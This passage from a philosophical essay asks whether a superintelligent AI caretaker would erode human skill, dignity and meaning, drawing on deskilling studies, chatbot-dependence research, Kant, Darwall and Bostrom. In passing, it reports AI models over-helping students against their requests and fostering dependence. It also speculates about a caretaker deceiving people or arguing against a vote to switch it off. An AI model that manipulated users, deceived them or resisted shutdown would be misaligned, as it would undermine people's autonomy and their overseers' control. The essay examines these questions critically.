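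The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected number of growths, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. According to the review, the study compared two short periods in one country without randomisation, so seasonal variation or a change in the patients could explain the result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against attributing the result to AI alone.

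Lack of practice is not an obvious explanation either, because the doctors still worked without AI almost half the time in the later period, doing 648 examinations without it and 734 with it. If the fall was real, perhaps they had become used to a screen that showed them where to look. In that case, switching the AI off now and then might not be enough to preserve a skill.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Among less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The remaining gain almost vanished once the researchers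 allowed for differences between individual doctors. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

The experienced Norwegians are the better comparison with the Polish doctors. AI didn't improve their results even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it. There were also only six of them, and the statistics don't rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points. A modest loss is compatible with both studies. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls the findings a "reassuring signal".

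### What people ask chatbots to decide

Medical skill is a narrow case, and Mill was more worried about people's judgement in general. The closest evidence on that comes from conversations with chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

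Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software. Some people asked Claude for the exact wording of messages to a romantic partner, sent them, and later told Claude "it wasn't me". Others asked for guidance on almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first.

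In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks received a larger share of favourable ratings than average. Ratings were lower when people showed signs, often by expressing regret, that they had acted against their own values. A caretaker that treated approval as evidence of good care would therefore often learn to do too much, and the people who had lost most might never complain, like the contented subjects Tocqueville described.

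Anthropic was studying its own product here, and single conversations cannot show whether anyone's abilities declined over time. Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. People who use satellite navigation have mostly lost the ability to steer by the stars, and are no worse off. In their view, a loss matters when people need the skill to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values, or to act on those values. By this standard, it would not matter if people under a caretaker forgot how to do long division, but it would matter if they could no longer tell whether they were happily married without asking it.

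In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested AI models rather than people. They sent 3,000 simulated requests to 25 models and had another model score the replies on six kinds of behaviour. In the tests of learning, a student typically asks for help with a problem and says not to give the answer directly. The average score was 33.5%, and the typical reply explained everything and then gave the answer. In the tests of important decisions, such as whether to leave a job, the average was 39.2%, and the typical reply expressed hesitation before recommending what to do.

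The models dated from 2025 or earlier and were tested on single messages. Human raters agreed only moderately with the AI judge, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. Still, the result on learning is striking because the students had asked for less help than they got. More capable models didn't reliably avoid such problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on refusing to act as a user's partner or personal adviser, but its later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

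### A plant and a film night

In 1976, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported the best-known experiment on care and dependence, in which the administrator of a Connecticut nursing home gave different talks to the residents of two floors. He reminded 47 people on one floor that they were responsible for their rooms, their time and their complaints, and let each of them choose a plant to look after and a night to see a film. He told 44 people on the other floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy. They also got plants, but the nurses would water them, and the staff chose their film night.

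Three weeks later, ratings by the residents, nurses and an interviewer suggested that 93% of the first group had improved overall, against 21% of the second. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 had died, compared with 13 of the 44. Rodin and Langer published a correction in 1978 because they had miscalculated the statistical test, and the difference in deaths was not significant at the usual 5% level. If the treatment made no difference, a standard test gives about a 9% chance of a gap at least that large. The researchers also assigned whole floors rather than individuals, so other differences between the floors could have affected the results. Many later accounts nonetheless cite the difference in deaths as proof that responsibility prolongs life.

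The improvement in mood and activity is more credible than the effect on survival, though the same doubt about the floors applies. In another study of the 1970s, Richard Schulz found that nursing-home residents who could control or predict visits from students did better at first, but declined sharply after the visits stopped. A caretaker that gave people responsibility and then took it back might leave them worse off than if it had never given it to them.

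### How far this applies to a caretaker

None of these studies lasted more than a few years, and all of their subjects grew up without AI. Under a caretaker, children would grow up with it and might never acquire the skills that the Polish doctors may have lost. The effect could therefore be much larger than these studies measured.

On the other hand, the colonoscopy system was designed to find more polyps, not to maintain doctors' skills. A superintelligence could give every child a patient private tutor and notice people's skills weakening long before they noticed themselves. The Norwegian trial is mildly discouraging about AI as a teacher, because the less experienced doctors improved while the AI was helping them but didn't keep the improvement. But that AI only pointed out polyps, and a good teacher would do more.

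How much the loss matters depends on what people would need the skills for. If the caretaker never failed and never left, people would have as little need to know how to run a power grid as most of them have now. But Goertzel's Nanny is supposed to leave, so people would need to know how to run everything by the end of its term. People also need some competence to notice that a caretaker has gone wrong, as Asimov's Byerley did when the production figures looked wrong.

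### Care that builds abilities

Good parents look after their children for years and usually make them more capable, so care itself cannot be the problem. Rousse uses this point, drawing on Gopnik and the writer Brian Christian. Christian thinks AI training is moving toward a caregiving relationship in which machines will eventually be the more capable party. He thinks they could enfeeble people by spoiling them, as bad parents spoil their children. A good caregiver often acts against what someone wants at the moment to help that person flourish. That would distinguish a good caretaker from one that collects favourable ratings, but it also brings back the problem of paternalism, since the caretaker would be deciding which of people's wishes to disregard.

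Rousse thinks Russell identified the wrong loss, and that the main danger is people losing the ability to care about things. He divides this ability into four skills: being open to being struck by something one wasn't looking for, putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without knowing how things will turn out, and keeping promises and repairing misunderstandings with others. Each skill needs practice, and an AI that always found the ideal partner, drafted the difficult letter or recommended the best option would take away the chances to practise them.

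This is a persuasive account of what people might miss in a life without friction, although he offers no evidence that the four skills decline. It also explains why Hinton's mothers would need to hold back as well as love. One of his own examples shows how much harm holding back could do. The phrase "sexual harassment", which came into use in the 1970s, helped women to recognise a common mistreatment at work and organise against it. A caretaker in 1950 could have supplied the phrase, or simply stopped the harassment. If it had waited so that women could develop by finding the words themselves, millions of them would have put up with the harassment for another 25 years.

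### What the caretaker would have to withhold

A caretaker that wanted people to stay capable would have to withhold some answers, decisions and rescues. Colonoscopy gives a rough idea of the harm this could do. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If the caretaker switched the AI off for one examination in five to keep doctors in practice, about 16 in every 1,000 patients would leave with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. If the AI were instead always used except when it was out of service, 1% of the time, and doctors without practice then found adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients, their loss of skill would lead to a missed adenoma in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. So keeping doctors in practice as a backup would do far more harm than it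 prevented, even if the practice worked.

Simulators could prevent most of this harm. Doctors could practise on artificial patients, and a superintelligence could make the simulations extremely realistic. This would probably work for technical skills, since pilots already train this way. It would work less well for judgement and responsibility if Mill was right that people think hard only when the result matters. The nursing-home residents were looking after real plants, and if the nurses had secretly watered the plants every night, the residents would only have seemed responsible for them.

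It also matters who would be harmed. The climber would bear most of the risk of her own attempt, so a caretaker that valued her abilities would have a strong reason to let her go, and would have to refrain from quietly clearing loose rocks from her route. In the colonoscopy case, a patient would get cancer so that a doctor could practise. Few people would accept that on a stranger's behalf, and a child could gain no skill from untreated leukaemia. A caretaker could reasonably withhold help mainly where the people who would suffer are also the ones who would learn.

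That rule doesn't work for politics, which was Mill's main concern. Suppose 10,000 towns run their own water supplies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of an error that kills five people. Self-government in this one matter would lead to about 50 deaths a year, including some children who had no vote. The caretaker could prevent all of these deaths by running the waterworks itself. It could make the same argument for taking over the hospitals, roads and schools, and each time it would be right that doing so would save lives.

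One compromise is for the caretaker to prevent disasters but leave people to deal with their own setbacks, as sensible parents do. Sharma and colleagues make a similar exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come before their empowerment. But the less people can manage, the more situations count as a crisis, so the caretaker would take over more and people would become even less capable.

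Drills might slow the loss of ability. For one month a year, a region could run its hospitals, courts and waterworks without the caretaker, on a date fixed in advance that the caretaker could not postpone. Some people would die who would otherwise have lived. But the drill would show how much ability the region had lost and give voters some evidence of their own about life without the caretaker. Voters would learn much less about a war with weapons that the caretaker had been keeping from everyone, because it could not reasonably release those weapons for practice.

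## Whether a life under care can have dignity and meaning

Even if drills kept people as capable as they are now, they could still complain that the caretaker insulted them, or that it left them nothing worth doing. Dignity depends on how a caretaker treats people and meaning on what their lives contain, so either complaint can be true without the other. The Culture's agents probably tricked Gurgeh into the most absorbing adventure of his life, which gave him a purpose but also insulted him. A rich heir whom everyone treats with perfect respect may still find nothing worth doing.

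### Kant's objection to fatherly government

In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, Kant described a ruler who treats the people benevolently, as a father treats his children, as "the greatest conceivable despotism". Even if the ruler is intelligent and unselfish, his subjects must wait for him to judge how they ought to be happy, and they depend on his kindness for his wanting them to be happy at all. Kant thought each person may seek happiness in his own way, provided he leaves others the same freedom.

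Part of his argument is that people disagree about happiness and keep changing their minds, so nobody can base a general law on it. A superintelligence could avoid this problem by making a separate plan for each person. But even a plan that suited someone perfectly would be a gift that she had no right to demand or refuse.

By this standard, Goertzel's Nanny, which would abolish disease and involuntary death, and Hinton's mothers, who would want people to be happy, are both fatherly governments. Alexander's Night Watchman is not, because it only protects each person's freedom against everybody else, which is roughly what Kant thought a state was for. It might still be despotic in another sense. Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* says he also used the word for a government in which the same person makes the laws and carries them out, and a watchman that interpreted its own rules would come close to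 doing both.

The essay also contains an argument against agreeing to a handover. Kant held that no contract can turn a person into something like a domestic animal, for others to use as they please, even if they promise not to maim or kill him. Someone who signed away all his rights would lose the right to make contracts, so the contract would cancel itself. If that is correct, even a unanimous vote to give a godlike AI unlimited power would be void. The reasoning is somewhat hasty, though, since people can validly use a power for the last time, as a king does when he abdicates.

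Kant also gives critics of a caretaker less support than they might hope. He thought a law was just if a whole people *could* agree to it, even if they would probably refuse when asked, and a caretaker could use that argument against a vote to switch it off. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues that Kant always supported enlightened absolute monarchy, as part of a transition to democratic self-government that the monarch himself would begin. A caretaker that taught people to govern themselves and then left might fit this model, but Goertzel's Nanny would not, because it has to hand power to a more intelligent AI.

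In "What Is Enlightenment?", Kant also blamed the governed for their dependence. He thought most people gladly stay immature, out of laziness and cowardice, when they can rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a physician for diet. He added that their kindly guardians make sure they see independence as dangerous. His complaint resembles the worry about lost skills, but someone who kept all her skills and never used her own judgement would still be immature in his sense.

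### Care, respect and a climber who will regret it

Stephen Darwall's distinction between care and respect explains why a ruler's kindness does not answer Kant's objection. Caring for someone means wanting what is good for her, for her own sake. Respecting her means accepting that she has the authority to decide, so that her will gives other people a reason to act regardless of what is good for her.

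In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) illustrates the difference with a daughter who refuses to eat broccoli. When she is a small child, her parents may treat the refusal merely as evidence about her welfare, for instance that eating it will be unpleasant. When she is middle-aged and comes home to stay, it is objectionable for them even to urge her to eat it over her protests. Suppose they take full account of how much independence contributes to her welfare, and still conclude that she would be better off if they pestered her. Darwall says they would almost certainly be mistaken, but his main objection is that they have let her welfare settle a question that was hers to decide.

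The argument is important because it applies even to a caretaker that is always right. Better forecasts would improve the care it gives people without making it respect them more.

Respecting people's choices is also different from maximizing the number of free choices. Darwall imagines a case in which interfering with one person's choice would shock a bystander out of interfering with a third person's. If free choice were just a good to be increased, nothing would count against interfering, because either way one person would choose freely and one would not. But if each person has a claim to choose for herself, interfering wrongs the first person, whatever it does for the third. A caretaker may want to close the mountain because of the 200 deaths a year, but on Darwall's account it owes each climber respect for her own choice, and the number of deaths does not cancel that. Darwall does say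 that people have the authority to choose for themselves "within certain limits", and the hard cases would be about those limits.

Suppose the caretaker is 70% sure that a climber will regret her planned climb if she survives it, because she will lose several fingers to frostbite. Respect requires the caretaker to tell her, since she can't properly decide about a risk that is hidden from her, and to explain its reasons if she asks. After that it should drop the subject. Reminding her every morning, or getting her mother to phone, would be pestering her for her own good. Refusing her a rope would be worse if the caretaker controlled all the ropes, because it would amount to forbidding the climb.

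The woman with the missing fingers will also have wishes of her own, so it's natural to ask why her younger self's should prevail. She would have a real grievance if the caretaker had hidden its forecast. But if she complains only that it let her choose, she is implying that somebody should overrule competent adults who will probably regret their decisions, and that rule would also apply to her next decision.

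*Respect for personal autonomy, human dignity, and the problems of self-directedness* considers competent people who act irrationally and harm themselves. It treats forcing them to stop as an offence against their dignity, but gives their choices only a claim to be left alone, not a claim to be helped. A caretaker that followed this view would not lock up alcohol to stop a competent man from drinking himself to death, but it would not have to serve him drinks. *Positive Alignment* asks when an AI may resist what users say they want for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. It calls such questions underexplored. Darwall would answer the first by saying that an AI may almost never use force to override competent adults' decisions about their own lives.

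*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) defines dignity in a way that makes it more fragile, as an especially weighty kind of respect owed to someone because a community treats them as a person. On this view, appealing to dignity is a "debate stopper", a way of refusing to discuss whether someone may be used as a mere means. A kind caretaker would not use people that way, so it could meet this standard and still overrule them for their own good. And if dignity depends on how a community treats people, a caretaker that was by far the community's most powerful member could weaken it just by behaving differently.

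### What makes a life meaningful

A respectful caretaker would leave the climber free to go, but the climber would still need a reason to go. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked whether people want anything from life besides good experiences. He imagined a machine that stimulates the brain of someone floating in a tank, so that she believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses the experiences before she enters. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and to be a certain kind of person, and because the tank would confine them to a world that people had made.

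Some of the reluctance may be dislike of change. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay.

A caretaker need not deceive anyone, so it is more like Nozick's *result machine* than his experience machine. The result machine produces in the real world whatever result a person would have produced. A novel could be written, a patient cured or a river cleaned without the person having to do anything. Nozick objected that such machines live people's lives for them.

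Susan Wolf, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), holds that a life has meaning when someone loves things that are worth loving and actively engages with them. A devoted parent would meet this standard, but Prime Intellect's pleasure-seekers would not. Wolf argues that feeling fulfilled is not enough. If the gods gave Sisyphus a drug that made him delight in pushing his rock uphill forever, she thinks his life would still lack something. Worthwhile work is not enough either if the person doing it finds it boring.

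A caretaker that promoted meaning in Wolf's sense would have to judge which activities were worthwhile, and so might look down on people's choices. Rousse uses a more permissive idea, that people care when some things matter to them. He points out that drug cartels care about their operations too, so ethical limits have to come from somewhere else. A caretaker could promote this kind of care without judging people's activities, but the result might be a world of people content with pointless tasks, like a Sisyphus who enjoys pushing his rock.

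### Losing work and losing every other need

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what people would live for if they built superintelligence safely and used it well. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains the book's central distinction between *shallow redundancy*, in which machines do all the jobs, and *deep redundancy*, in which people's effort becomes unnecessary for almost anything, including improving themselves. For example, tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and an AI could edit a new language into someone's brain. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He wondered whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs".

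John Maynard Keynes worried about shallow redundancy in 1930, when he warned that the end of scarcity would deprive mankind of "its traditional purpose". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to take this worry more seriously now. In 2013 data, the jobs that machines could most easily do were less satisfying and meaningful to the people in them. In 2023 data that pattern had disappeared, because generative AI can do many of the tasks of teachers, therapists and senior executives. The comparison measures which jobs are exposed to AI, not whether anyone has lost one.

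Bostrom's remedy for shallow redundancy is a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation. He considers shallow redundancy a relatively superficial problem, and he is probably right, since retired people often manage without jobs. Gregory Conti fears that AI will destroy the achievements through which people find a vocation. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) offers an answer similar to Bostrom's, arguing that AI may make lazy people duller but may also inspire ambitious people to achieve more in science and art. That could be true of a tool that people direct, but it is harder to believe of a caretaker that would achieve the same things sooner without them.

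### What Bostrom thinks would survive

Against deep redundancy, Bostrom sets out what The Independent reports as "five rings of defence".

Pleasure is the innermost ring. Bostrom calls it intellectually uninteresting but thinks it might be the single most important thing, and he suspects that people who sneer at it would change their minds if they tried what advanced technology could provide. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines a walk in the woods that combines the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity. Nozick's objection applies fully here, because a tank could supply all of this pleasure.

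The next ring, *experience texture*, gives the pleasure an object, such as beauty, truth or goodness. This answers Nozick's objection better, since a theorem that someone enjoys understanding is true whether or not a machine proved it first. Enhanced minds could appreciate far more than people can now, but they might eventually run out of profound things to appreciate. Bostrom replies that humbler pleasures renew themselves, and that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one a century earlier.

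Some activities are also worth doing for their own sake. If someone values dancing itself, a robot that dances better cannot replace her own dancing.

*Artificial purpose* adds a goal. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so dropping it in by hand would defeat the purpose. People could similarly adopt goals that rule out asking the caretaker for help. The last ring, *sociocultural entanglement*, consists of purposes that come from relationships and traditions. A gift that someone makes by hand expresses something that a better one from a machine would not. Alexander adds that no robot can fast for him on Yom Kippur, and that if a grandmother hoped her descendants would remember her after she died, only they can fulfill that hope.

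Whether this amounts to meaning depends on the theory. Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of the subject, thinks a meaningful life has to be oriented toward the good in a way that actually produces value, which people whose efforts were redundant could not do. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate the good, and asks why that isn't enough. In his own theory, as Hammerton explains it, a meaningful life needs an encompassing purpose that goes beyond a person's ordinary concerns, and need not produce anything. (Calum Chace's blog attributes this requirement to Metz.)

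Reviewers have complained that Bostrom's book doesn't reach a verdict. One reviewer, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, calls it a survey of all possible answers. Hammerton objects that Bostrom suggests wonderful experiences might make up for a shortage of meaning but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other, so nobody can tell whether the experiences would be enough.

### Games as the ideal life

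Bernard Suits described a similar utopia in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue led by the idle insect of Aesop's fable. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His utopians have machines that satisfy every need, so all their obstacles are unnecessary. A man who misses useful work takes up carpentry, though he could have a house at once. Another does science, though the computers already hold the answers, much as people do crosswords without looking up the solution. Both are playing games, and the Grasshopper concludes that game-playing is the ideal of existence.

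He then has a vision of how it ends. The utopians decide that if their lives are only games, they are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. So the best-known defence of games as the ideal life includes a prediction that people could not bear it.

John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), thinks a life under care could have dignity and meaning. He fears that automation will cut the link between what people do and the good that results, and turn them into passive recipients of benefits. People could respond by merging with machines to keep up, which he calls a *cyborg utopia*, or by giving up the competition and devoting themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits, which he calls a *virtual utopia*. He prefers the virtual one, which doesn't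 have to involve a computer simulation. A chess player knows that the king is a piece of wood, but her skill, friendships and self-control are real, and she would lose them in Nozick's experience machine.

The survival of chess supports Danaher's view. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) also treats chess as a precedent for living alongside AI. It warns against basing human worth on a shrinking list of things AI cannot yet do, an approach it compares to a "god of the gaps".

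Alexander is less sure that sport would last. He imagines a computer that predicts from an athlete's genes and training plan exactly how much she will lift in two years. If people had artificial bodies, the best-built one would win. Perfect forecasts might ruin a game, but imperfect ones clearly don't. Under the standard rating formula, a chess player rated 400 points above her opponent can expect to score about 91%, and such games still take place. People could agree not to look at the forecasts and to compete in ordinary bodies, but Alexander thinks fair sport would then need "some kind of Luddite surveillance state". A caretaker could easily enforce such an agreement, but it would then be the referee in everybody's favourite pursuits.

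### Yudkowsky's Fun Theory and the unrescued climber

In the Fun Theory posts of 2008 and 2009, which include "Amputation of Destiny", Yudkowsky wanted the future to offer difficult challenges with lasting consequences, not just games. He noted that saving the world in a video game feels much less triumphant than really saving it would. As in his essay on CEV, he thought a superintelligence could improve the background rules but should leave people to steer their own lives. He also argued that offering someone an option can harm her. If a machine could finish her novel at any moment, she would have to turn it down every day for years.

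A caretaker built on Fun Theory would refuse some harmless requests that the Sysop would have granted, to keep other things worth doing. Someone who just wanted a finished novel could fairly call that paternalism.

Bostrom mentions that people could be given a choice by keeping some places free of utopia, where anyone who died would really be dead. Alexander considers this the best idea in the book, but asks what happens when a climber in such a zone falls into a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice and wants rescuing. May she waive rescue in advance? Respecting her seems to mean rescuing her, because she is a competent adult saying what she wants, and the instruction she gave last month carries no more weight. But if a shout always brought help, the mountain would no longer kill 1 in 50 climbers, and she would not get the climb she wanted. The caretaker could keep no sensors in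 the zone, so that it never had to refuse a call for help, but that would be hard to reconcile with searching for hidden weapons workshops.

Only volunteers should face natural dangers. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) quotes Bostrom's mockery of people who would preserve suffering because it is natural. Bostrom imagines advanced visitors to Earth who insist on preserving its ecosystem "in its natural splendor", including its psychopaths.

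### Purposes that someone else could fulfil

Most people would want to be useful in ordinary ways. A baker might get up at four to make 200 loaves for her village, but if the caretaker would supply 200 better ones whenever she stayed in bed, the village would eat whether or not she worked. If the caretaker stopped supplying bread so that the village really depended on her, her work would matter, but only because the caretaker had arranged it, like a father who leaves some carrots for his child to chop. Critics object that in either case she has lost the purpose that a baker had in 1900.

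This is the strongest objection to Bostrom's optimism, and his more elaborate answers don't resolve it. Alexander describes one in which a person pledges to be sad unless somebody else climbs Everest, so that the climber can make a real difference by cheering that person up. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky, and the climber would probably find it hard to take seriously.

A better reply is that artificial purposes already fill much of life. People grow tomatoes that cost more than the ones in the shops, and sing in choirs when far better recordings are free. They know about the easier option and still enjoy what they do. But nearly all of them also have jobs, children or ailing parents who need them, so their contentment shows that artificial purposes are a good part of life but not that they would be enough on their own.

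The complaint about arranged purposes is weaker. Teachers set exercises and football associations organise cups, and the effort people put into them is real. The harm seems to come from deception. If the baker learned that the caretaker had been burning her loaves and feeding the village other food, she would feel that she had wasted those years. She would feel much less cheated if the village had openly decided to eat only bread the villagers made. If Prime Intellect left Caroline and Lawrence in a staged world, as it may have, it deceived them as the caretaker deceived the baker.

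Some purposes also need a particular person. A man who promises his brother that the fence will be mended can have a robot do it, but if he promises to spend Sunday mending it with him, he has to be there himself. The same is true of apologising, forgiving someone and sitting with a dying friend. Keeping promises is one of the skills that Rousse wants AI to support, because a system that merely caters to people supports "ease and leisure but not meaning". He also points out that caring about something never comes to an end, since there is always more that could go well or badly for it, so in that respect people would still have something to do even in a solved world.

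Raising one's own child is the most important and most difficult example. Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia* describes a world in which everything "from parenting to pastimes" may be redundant. A caretaker could change nappies, teach fractions and stay patient at night better than any father, but it could not be the child's father, and most children want theirs. Still, if a child would do much better in the machine's care, acting on her father's wish to raise her himself would serve him at her expense. Parents could keep the role with a clear conscience only if they were good enough at it, or if having a human parent was itself a large part of what was good for the child.

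Goods like these also depend on what the other person wants. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, said that a friend still preferred talking to him about her problems over talking to an AI, but that this was not true of all her friends. If a caretaker were the best listener in the world, people might stop needing one another without anyone deciding that they should. The caretaker could prevent this by deliberately being a worse companion, but then it would be deciding for lonely people that they should wait for a human friend.
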